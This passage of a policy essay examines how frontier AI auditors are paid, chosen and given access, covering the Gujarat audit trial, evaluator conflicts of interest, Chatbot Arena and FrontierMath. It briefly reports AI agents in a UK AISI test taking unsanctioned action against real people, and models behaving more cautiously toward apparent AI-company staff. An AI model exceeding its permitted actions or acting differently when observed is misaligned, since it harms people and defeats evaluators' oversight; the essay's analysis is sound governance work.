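2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a step known as back-checking.
4. In the second year, they tied part of the auditor's pay to how well the original readings matched the repeats.

The researchers also repeated measurements at control plants to check how honestly auditors reported under the ordinary system. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot in the air), but the researchers found that 59% did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from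 the worst polluters.

This is much better evidence than the usual comparison of companies that happen to have different auditors, because the researchers randomly chose which plants got the new system. But they introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without the back-checks, or how much central payment would achieve without either.

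Several features of the trial would be hard to reproduce in AI. Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by AI developers, acknowledges that few organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely. If only three can, each will keep auditing the same companies, and the problem of familiarity will return. Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could punish them based on an honest report, while a company that volunteers for an AI audit may face no consequences.

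The largest difference is in the measurements. Engineers broadly agree on how to measure the dust coming out of a chimney. The Frontier Model Forum blames a lack of technical standards for differences in how assessors design their tests, which make the results hard to compare. Even with identical methods, a language model can answer the same question differently the second time, a point that Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* gives as a reason to repeat tests. Suppose that a model complies with 3% of dangerous requests, and that two honest auditors each try their own random 500. In 95% of cases, their results will differ by no more than about

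1.96 × √(2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 500) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. If the first auditor reports 2% and the back-check finds 4%, that doesn't prove that anybody cheated.

This weakens the deterrent. Let g be what an auditor gains from a false report, r the share of audits that someone rechecks, c the chance that a recheck exposes a false report, and L what the auditor then loses. Lying doesn't pay if

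r × c × L > g

With one audit in five rechecked and c at 0.9, the loss must be more than 5.6 times the gain. If noisy tests reduce c to 0.3, the loss must be nearly 17 times the gain, and a small non-profit may not have that much to lose.

A second auditor can avoid chance variation in the model's replies by re-scoring the saved answers from the first audit instead of running the model again. This would expose false scoring, but not a poor choice of questions. Central payment doesn't require settled tests, so it would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy for AI audits.

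### An oversight board

Raji and colleagues propose a board to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed. The energy company had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting and was afraid of losing a lucrative client. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of public companies.

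The AI board could belong to a public agency or be a separate public-interest institution. It would set the scope and standards of audits and monitor the auditors. It would also write the rules on independence, including whether auditors must rotate, whether they may sell other services to the companies they audit, and how to discipline those who break the standards. Raji and colleagues also prefer that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor.

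The last suggestion goes further than the reform after Enron, which had the PCAOB inspect financial auditors' work but still let American companies choose and pay those auditors. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better audits than auditors it was not allowed to inspect, who typically audited foreign companies. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, but it suggests that inspection can help even when companies pay their auditors.

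Accreditation is the other common safeguard. Of the 13 audit systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed, six let a company choose and pay a private third-party auditor, for example to check children's products or organic food. All six required the auditor to have accreditation. Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors and gives an oversight body something to take away from a dishonest one. It doesn't change who picks among the accredited firms. (The EU's AI Office has also held a workshop on what qualifications and independence to require, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.)

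Someone also has to decide which systems to audit. The board could audit all of a handful of leading developers, but not every hiring tool, tenant screening score and benefits algorithm in a country. Raji and colleagues suggest a national incident reporting system, which would collect complaints from the public and direct auditors to the systems that people repeatedly complain about. Complaints can be a good guide. Those about American nursing homes, for example, predicted how the homes did at later inspections.

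Reports from the public can also mislead, because people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems to city hotlines. People also can't complain about an algorithm if they don't know it was used on them. Raji and colleagues therefore want public disclosure of the algorithms in use, and active efforts to collect reports from minorities. They also want auditors to ask narrow questions, because an auditor can say more clearly whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act than whether it is "biased".

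### The evaluators' own rules

Until there is such a board, evaluators are writing rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on September 18, 2026, a few days after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Ho, one of the researchers behind the oversight board proposal. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five clauses:

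1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or has other significant commercial business with them. They accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.
2. **Different viewpoints.** Each company embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them make public where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
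3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The redaction process has a time limit and can protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** The company doesn't punish evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. They have some protection from lawsuits, and funding that continues if the findings are bad.
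5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders, and can talk to staff candidly and alone.

The first clause still allows a company to choose its evaluator and pay a fee, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. A fixed fee removes the direct incentive to report favorable findings, but the evaluator may still fear losing the next contract. The fourth clause is meant to address that fear, but the signatories don't specify who would provide the continuing funds. The term "intellectual property" in the third clause is broad enough that a company could apply it to most details of how it trains a model. The signatories also ask for much more access than OpenAI gave in its November pilots.

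The letter gives AEF-1, the forum's standard for third-party evaluations, as an example of how to put such conditions into practice. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, have begun to use it. An evaluator completes a checklist about the conditions under which it worked and publishes the answers. Section 2.2 requires that the developer did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. For most conflicts of interest short of control, AEF-1 relies on disclosure. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts clearly. Its more specific items cover equity stakes, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator and shares held by a staff member's spouse, and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

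### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these rules make evaluators look independent when they aren't. In his first article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced the money and staff behind the forum's members. People involved in the forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), about what he considered its loopholes.

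The clearest loophole concerns jobs. The checklist covers people who "simultaneously" work for the developer, so it misses someone who left last month, recently finished a consulting contract or has an offer pending. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".
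- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's checklist did not show the earlier job.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI credits as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

He is right about this gap, and one more line in the checklist would close it. The first example is less damning than it sounds because he took it from the disclosure section of METR's own report. METR applies a broader test than the checklist does, considering whether full details of a conflict would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust" in the assessment. The general duty in section 2.4 could also cover all three cases, but people filling in a checklist tend to answer only the questions on it.

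Section 2.2 also has a gap on competitors, because it would not stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule Goodfire out. (Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.) Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

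To show how several conflicts of interest can combine, Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister. Their father has invested in the company, and the father's charity funds the evaluator. While he is evaluating his sister's company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, and he worries that a critical report would lose him the job and any future invitation. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this.

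A disclosure form can easily cover the family ties and the job offer, but donors are harder. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether people would trust evaluators of BP and Shell whose money came from oil investors through a charity. Most people probably wouldn't. His diagrams show connections but don't show that any donor has changed a finding, and he writes that his point is about the structure and how the public sees it. A sensible minimum would be for evaluators to publish the names of their large donors and those donors' known stakes in AI companies.

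Disclosing conflicts of interest helps least when the conflict is an evaluator's desire for the company to grant it access again, because every evaluator shares that conflict. If they all disclose it, readers can't tell which reports to discount.

### An unpaid evaluator

An auditor that takes no payment may still depend on the company it audits, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no money for its assessment between August and October and used its free tokens mostly for data analysis. It meets the commercial criteria in the open letter. Anthropic said in its October announcement that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team can work only on Anthropic's laptops, and only for as long as Anthropic allows, so it arguably fails the operational requirement.

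METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports in May and again in November, and Anthropic gave it more access in between. This record is reassuring so far, because an evaluator mainly concerned with staying in Anthropic's favour would have kept both criticisms private.

One organisation's record doesn't settle the matter, however. Anthropic benefits from having a reputable critic, so it has reason to tolerate a fair amount of criticism. Nobody knows how it would respond to a finding that should stop a release. Outsiders would also find it hard to notice a report that was slightly softer than it might have been. The open letter bars retaliation in general terms, but the protections it lists concern lawsuits and funding, and it doesn't mention companies declining to renew access.

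A better contract would set the period of access in advance and require the company to publish its reasons if it ends access early. The company would also gain less by removing a critical evaluator if a third party chose the replacement. These terms would place little burden on an honest company.

### Accenture

On the day the open letter appeared, Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming, assessing alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, a much larger effort than that of the six-person METR team. This investment is not a fee for auditing Anthropic.

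Accenture already had other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that the two would fund a centre within Accenture to design Claude-based products for Accenture's clients. Accenture would also train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), and had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier.

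On these facts, Accenture fails the letter's first clause, since a programme involving 30,000 people is hard to call insignificant. But Accenture could pass Anthropic's test of financial dependence, because it has annual revenue of about $70 billion and would survive losing Anthropic as a partner.

Enron shows why the letter's test is the better one. The $52 million that Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen as a whole didn't depend on Enron either, but the partners who worked on the account did. Accenture's conflict may be worse in one respect, because it sells the product it evaluates. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe for businesses, it would be advising against a product that thousands of its colleagues are paid to promote. The partnership with OpenAI might make Accenture less inclined to favour one developer over the other, but it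 also gives Accenture another reason to play down risks that affect both.

There is still a case for using Accenture, because it knows how companies use AI in practice and can hire on a scale that non-profits can't, when suitable evaluators are scarce. The rule for the heart panels suggests a compromise in which Accenture could run tests and supply transcripts that others can recheck, while an organisation with no Claude business decides whether the results meet the standard. If Accenture also makes that judgment, readers should treat its work as a supplier's review of its partner's product, not as an independent audit.

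### The charge of a shared outlook

Some critics worry more about the evaluators' own beliefs than about the companies' influence. Bak-Coleman writes that many of the forum's members grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations and careers to where they will do the most good. Some of its largest donors treat preventing human extinction from AI as a priority. One of his examples is Page Hedley, the head of Guidelight, who worked at OpenAI, at a Georgetown research centre with effective altruist funding, and at Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to the movement. Bak-Coleman himself considers it a crank claim that AI is about to destroy humanity.

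Unlike the others, this charge is about overstating danger. An evaluator who has spent a career worrying about extinction may do that, while one who wants a company's goodwill will tend to understate danger. The two biases don't reliably cancel out. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, which is some evidence that METR doesn't habitually overstate danger.

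A shared outlook probably has more effect on which questions evaluators ask. OpenAI's first four pilots all concern misbehaving models and how to monitor or correct them, and none is about discrimination in hiring or lending. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than people. Bak-Coleman counts the centre among the few exceptions in the forum's membership.

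The evaluators partly answer this in the open letter, whose second clause asks for several organisations with different views and expertise. Its signatories include Joy Buolamwini, who exposed racial and gender bias in facial recognition, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of predictions of AI catastrophe. Transluce has also evaluated how models behave in conversations about mental health. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because signing the letter doesn't get a sceptic into OpenAI, and the companies still decide whom to invite.

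### Who could pay

As Anthropic acknowledges, there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Five models are possible, and the main difference between them is who can cut off the money:

| Model | Who can cut off the money | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company fee | The company under audit | Grows with the amount of work | Rewards lenient auditors |
| Philanthropy | Donors | No fee from the company | Unpredictable, and donors may own AI shares |
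| Levy or pooled fund | Whoever runs the fund | No single company can punish an auditor | Companies may capture the fund or stay out |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer loses money if the audit is wrong | Policies cap what the insurer pays |
| Government | Legislators and ministers | Can come with legal powers | Political pressure and a shortage of experts |

Philanthropic funding has let evaluators such as METR work without charging fees. A plan published in Tech Policy Press describes this funding as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund instead. The plan takes inspiration from Germany's TÜV organisations, which began by inspecting steam boilers, and argues for creating trusted institutions before the first disaster. With a common fund, an auditor's income would no longer depend on one company's payment. But the companies would still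 share an interest in lenient audits, so they shouldn't also run the fund.

An insurer that will have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes has a direct financial reason to find out how often it makes them, and can charge a higher premium or refuse cover if the audit goes badly. Insurance could work well for frequent, limited harms such as wrong advice to customers. It is less suited to catastrophes, because the insurer has no past claims to price from and loses nothing beyond the limit of the policy. Insurers also compete for customers, and can do so by asking for an easier audit.

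Governments can test for dangers that involve classified knowledge, such as nuclear weapons, and don't need to win another contract from the company they are testing. But they struggle to recruit the staff they need. A 2022 US bill would have added 75 positions at the Federal Trade Commission, partly because the agency lacked the capacity to audit algorithms itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. It therefore recommends that the government supervise private auditors instead of testing systems itself.

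Under this proposal, a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. This is the closest of the current plans to what worked in Gujarat, since the company would neither choose the auditor nor pay it directly. To match Gujarat fully, the clearinghouse would also need to have a second auditor recheck a random sample of the work.

If Anthropic put its $1 billion into such a fund, and each evaluator cost $500,000 a year including computing, the fund could support 400 evaluators for five years. Money therefore needn't be an obstacle. The difficulty is that the fee would be optional. The plants in Gujarat had to be audited, but an AI company that expected a bad report could decline to join the clearinghouse and keep hiring its own auditors.

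## Who should run the platform?

An honest, well-paid auditor may still depend on a platform that someone else controls. The auditor decides what to test and judges the results. The platform's operator provides the machines, software or data for the work, and usually has four powers:

- choosing which projects may run
- holding any secret test questions
- keeping the records of what each person did
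- cutting off users who break the rules

An operator that abuses these powers can spoil a good audit, for example by turning down a critical project or letting a company see the questions in advance.

Several organisations can share control of the platform. In the first double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AVERI was the auditor, MLCommons supplied the secret questions and OpenMined provided the software. But OpenMined reports that the enclaves were in Google's own cloud, so Google owned the machines used to test its model and could have switched them off.

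### The operators so far

| Operator | What it offers auditors | Who governs it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Free API use for chosen researchers; deeper access in pilots | The developer | The developer |
| OpenMined | PySyft, software that runs approved code on material the auditor can't copy | A non-profit | Grants and donations |
| Transluce | Docent, software for analysing what AI agents did | A non-profit with its own board | Donors |
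| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Inspect, software for testing language models | The UK government | Taxpayers |
| AI Verify Foundation | AI Verify and Project Moonshot, testing software | A body set up by Singapore's government | Singapore's government |
| National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) | The internals of open-weight models | Northeastern University | The US National Science Foundation |
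| MLCommons | Shared benchmarks, some with secret questions | Its members, including AI companies | Members' fees |

Only the developer can give outsiders access to a closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered researchers free API credits, which reduce the cost but mostly provide the same black-box access that paying customers have. Deeper access has come through arrangements like OpenAI's November pilots. A developer-run platform can start quickly, but the developer then holds all four powers over the people examining it. The developer doesn't have to be the one controlling access, but NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from a US government agency, concludes that someone needs to vet researchers and to monitor and limit their access, because of the risks to security and privacy.

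Organisations that only publish software have much less power. UK AISI released Inspect as open source in April 2024, and anyone can download and run it without asking the institute. It handles long conversations, models that use tools, and tests in which one model grades another's answers. In 2026, UK AISI released another free tool, which saves computing by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough. Singapore's AI Verify combines technical tests with a checklist of how a company manages its system, and Project Moonshot adds benchmarks and red-teaming for language models. PySyft is also open source, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *PySyft* lists the United Nations and the US Census Bureau among the software's users, based on what OpenMined reported.

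Transluce's Docent helps auditors handle large volumes of evidence by searching transcripts of agents' work for odd behaviour and broken tests. Transluce says a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Docent can read Inspect's files directly. Transluce says that more than 25 organisations have used it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Apollo Research and government evaluators. When auditors share tools, their results are easier to compare, but a fault in a popular tool can affect all of their audits. Transluce also audits some of the companies that might use its software.

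None of this software comes with a model to test, but NDIF provides models free of charge and lets researchers read and change their internal activations. The NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build it. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* reports more than 110 published papers that used the service or its software. The models it lists include Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1. Because the weights are already public, the developers of these models can't cut off a researcher whose findings they dislike.

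NDIF has limited hardware and a limited choice of models. It has one machine with eight H200 chips and six with four older A40 chips each. The H200 machine has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, and Llama 405B takes up about 0.8 terabytes at its usual precision. That leaves too little room for DeepSeek R1, so someone has to decide whose experiment runs first. An auditor also can't use NDIF to examine closed models such as Claude or GPT, although methods developed there could later work on them.

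Some operators keep their tests secret. MLCommons holds the reserved questions used in the Gemini trial. Some of its members make the models it tests, so it has to keep those questions from its own members. Governments don't have that conflict. In July, NIST, the US standards agency, launched a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on data they never see (NIST, 2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will start with models that interpret images as well as text.

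Governments also have knowledge that other operators lack. When it set up AISI, the UK government argued that only governments can run tests on matters of national security, because these require very sensitive information. But the public can't judge a test without knowing something about its purpose. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing body, agreed to examine new models, the former White House official Devin Lynch said it would have to publish what it was testing for, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CAISI has also begun to look for ways to run tests on confidential material. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces an agreement to do joint research using PySyft.

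Whoever runs the platform's machines is also responsible for containing the AI systems that run on them. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A platform that hosts tests of capable agents therefore needs staff who can notice and stop such behaviour at any hour, and a small non-profit or university may struggle to provide them.

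### Chatbot Arena

The best-known evaluation platform is Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now simply Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B is

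1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested many unnamed versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta had 27 versions on the site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this in the paper.

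Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all versions are equally good. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of σ, the highest score will be too high on average by about 1.5σ with 10 versions and 2σ with 27. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The margin of error was about 21 points either way, so σ was about 11. With that error, a company with 27 equal versions could expect to gain about 22 points by luck.

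The paper's simulation gave larger gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the researchers chose the spread of the scores arbitrarily and that the effect fades as new votes come in. The operators estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. They also said, correctly, that the two scores for the identical model were within the margin of error, but this means that luck alone can move a model several places.

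New votes don't remove the other advantage, which is that the versions may really differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, slightly further apart than luck would usually explain. A company that tests 27 versions learns which one Arena's voters like best. Arena's operators defended this testing as a way to find the models people prefer, but the version voters like isn't necessarily the one the public gets. Willison (2025) quotes them as saying Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the version Meta had published.

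Companies also received very different amounts of data. A developer can see the user's request each time its model appears. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the result may not apply to the live site because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

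The operators also disputed the share of open models, giving it as 40.9% instead of 8.8%, but the two sides were mostly counting different things. Singh and colleagues reported 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only open weights, a total of 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues called the private testing an unstated policy. LMArena said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for. But it promised to say explicitly in future that companies could test several versions, which suggests the rules hadn't been clear. Singh and colleagues had a stronger case on retired models. They found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, while the official list had only 47.

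Arena has since fixed some of this. It keeps a public list of retired models. If a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company whose model appears early has to confirm in writing that it will release the same one. But Arena never adopted the researchers' first recommendation, to publish every score permanently. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows companies to test several versions with no stated limit, receive the results privately and withdraw any version before its release.

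Some rules have also become vaguer. In May 2025 LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* gave exact weights for how often each type of model would appear, and LMArena promised that from July it would publish all the votes behind the leaderboard. By October 2026 Arena promised only "a fraction of the data", which may or may not include all the votes, and reserved the right to make unspecified adjustments to how often models appear.

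Arena has meanwhile become a large business. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that it reached $100 million in annualised revenue from selling detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. At that rate, it takes in as much as NDIF's whole grant about every five weeks. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Some of the companies it ranks are now its customers, so clear rules matter more.

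An auditing platform could avoid Arena's main problem by registering every version of a model before testing starts. When a company released the model, the platform would publish how many versions the company had tested and each one's score. Companies could still experiment in private before release, and readers would know if a score was the best of 27 versions.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation, created FrontierMath to test models on very hard mathematics. It announced the benchmark in November 2024, but disclosed OpenAI's support only around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave the details. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions for all but a set of 50. That set was still unfinished, and OpenAI would receive only the problems.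 Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch's explanations don't quite match. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's associate director wrote that the contract limited what Epoch could say. Epoch later said that it had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and should have done so more systematically.

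None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The associate director said OpenAI had agreed not to, but only verbally, so outsiders had nothing to check. The Decoder quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score before testing the model on the reserved problems.

Even that test could detect only a large unfair advantage. Suppose a model can solve 25% of problems like these, with no help from having seen any of them. Its scores on the 250 problems that OpenAI had in full and on the 50 reserved ones could still differ by about 13 percentage points by chance. OpenAI also had the text of the reserved problems and could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them.

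A company under test shouldn't own the test or decide when the public learns of its involvement. If the operator needs the company's money, then before releasing any scores it should publish who paid, who owns the questions and who can see them. It should also finish the reserved questions by then, because people will draw conclusions from the first score long before a correction is published.

### A few insiders or many outsiders?

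An operator also has to decide how many people to let in and how much access to give them. One model in the comments NTIA received is the New York Federal Reserve, which keeps a team inside every major bank in the city. A small team like this can see nearly everything, and the company has few people to vet.

Auditors who work inside a company may come to share its point of view. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and join the staff for drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, or nobody can audit that part of the work. A team of six can't cover every role at a company with thousands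 of staff.

Having many outsiders can partly make up for their lack of access. If three insiders each have a 50% chance of finding a flaw, and they work independently, they will all miss it 12.5% of the time. A hundred independent outsiders who each have only a 2% chance will all miss it about 13% of the time, which is nearly as good. In practice, insiders who share an office and an outlook tend to miss the same things. But no number of outsiders could find some flaws, such as the setting that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring system.

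Outsiders may also see more typical behaviour from AI models. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported that leading models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. According to Krywko, answers to people who appeared to work at AI companies tended to be more cautious. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator on a company laptop could see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

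The usual objection to giving many outsiders access is that one of them will leak something. Contracts offer limited protection, because a company can't easily monitor hundreds of people or recover a secret once it is out. The UK government's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* argues for enforcing confidentiality through technology instead, so that independent audits can be done on a large scale.

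A platform could combine both approaches by extending Bucknall and Trager's trust-based tiers from a research API to everything it offers:

1. **Open:** anyone can test the public product from an ordinary account, use free tools such as Inspect, and report what they find.
2. **Vetted:** approved researchers can submit code to run on logs, data or unreleased models without copying them.
3. **Embedded:** a small team can use internal systems and talk to staff.

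The tiers would help most if findings could move between them. For example, if a member of the public notices a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice late in long conversations, a vetted researcher could measure in the logs how often this happens, and the embedded team could look for the cause in how the company trained the model. Findings should also move outwards. If the embedded team must withhold the evidence for a published conclusion, it could turn part of that conclusion into a test that vetted researchers can repeat.

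Tiers also give the company a new way to reward friendly researchers. If the company decides who moves up, it could keep a critic in the open tier for years without an outright refusal. An outside body should therefore make that decision, using published criteria such as relevant skill and a record of handling secrets safely. The company could object to a researcher, but it would have to give a specific security reason, and the researcher could appeal.

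Several organisations could run an auditing platform together, since its parts already exist separately. The developer would probably have to go on hosting its own model, because it is unlikely to hand the weights to anyone else. But a public body or an independent non-profit could approve projects and suspend users, and another organisation could hold the secret test questions. The developer and the public body could each keep a copy of the records, so that neither could change them unnoticed. Sharing control is slower than letting one organisation do everything, and a dispute could hold up an urgent test. For the most capable models, the extra protection seems worth the delay.

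### Records that let outsiders judge a platform

People who can't use a platform still need some way to tell whether it is fair. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary of the circumstances behind each audit. It covers six subjects:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what would make the result out of date
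- how they did it
- what access, time, computing and money they had
- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

For each subject, the auditors also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations. The card can be a section of an existing report, and the auditors can redact sensitive details.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside organisations, giving 0 for no information on a subject, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Thirteen of the reports had nothing on access, and 17 had nothing on selection or payment. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report could earn full marks by disclosing and justifying a poor arrangement. They also predate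 AEF-1, which covers much of the missing information.

An audit card describes one audit, but a biased operator may do most of its damage before an audit begins. A platform should also publish its access terms, including who can apply, what each tier offers, how long a decision takes and what can lead to a ban. It should keep old versions online, since Arena's rule changes are visible only because copies of its earlier rules survive.

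The most useful record would be a log of refused requests, like the one Transluce has promised for its OpenAI pilot. It should give the type of request, the decision, the reason and the time the decision took. If auditors propose 100 tests, the operator allows 80, and the model passes 76, the published pass rate is 95%. With the log, readers can calculate that the rate for all 100 tests could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, depending on the 20 refused tests.

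Some log entries would have to be vague, because a detailed request for a test related to biological weapons could itself be dangerous. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal that evaluators be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold hazardous datasets and details of successful attacks. The log could follow the same rule, with an independent reviewer checking the full entries. It would still miss requests that auditors never made because they expected a refusal, so a platform with very strict terms could have a very short log.

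## What does the law require companies to open to auditors?

Nearly all the access described so far depended on a company's consent. Companies could lawfully refuse access even if an auditing platform published every refusal. Legislators can change this by making a company undergo an audit, making it share data with outsiders, letting a regulator inspect its systems, or stopping it from punishing people who test those systems without permission.

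In December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States makes the developers of leading general-purpose models undergo an independent safety audit. Illinois has passed the first law that will, starting in 2028. These are the main instruments that governments have already adopted:

| Instrument | Who is covered | Who gets to look | Who chooses them | Maximum penalty | Status |
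|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly EU users | A private auditor | The company | 6% of worldwide turnover | In force |
| DSA, Article 40 | The same | Vetted researchers | A national regulator | 6% of worldwide turnover | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Developers of general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office or its experts | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
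| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Outside evaluators | The company | None of its own | In effect, voluntary |
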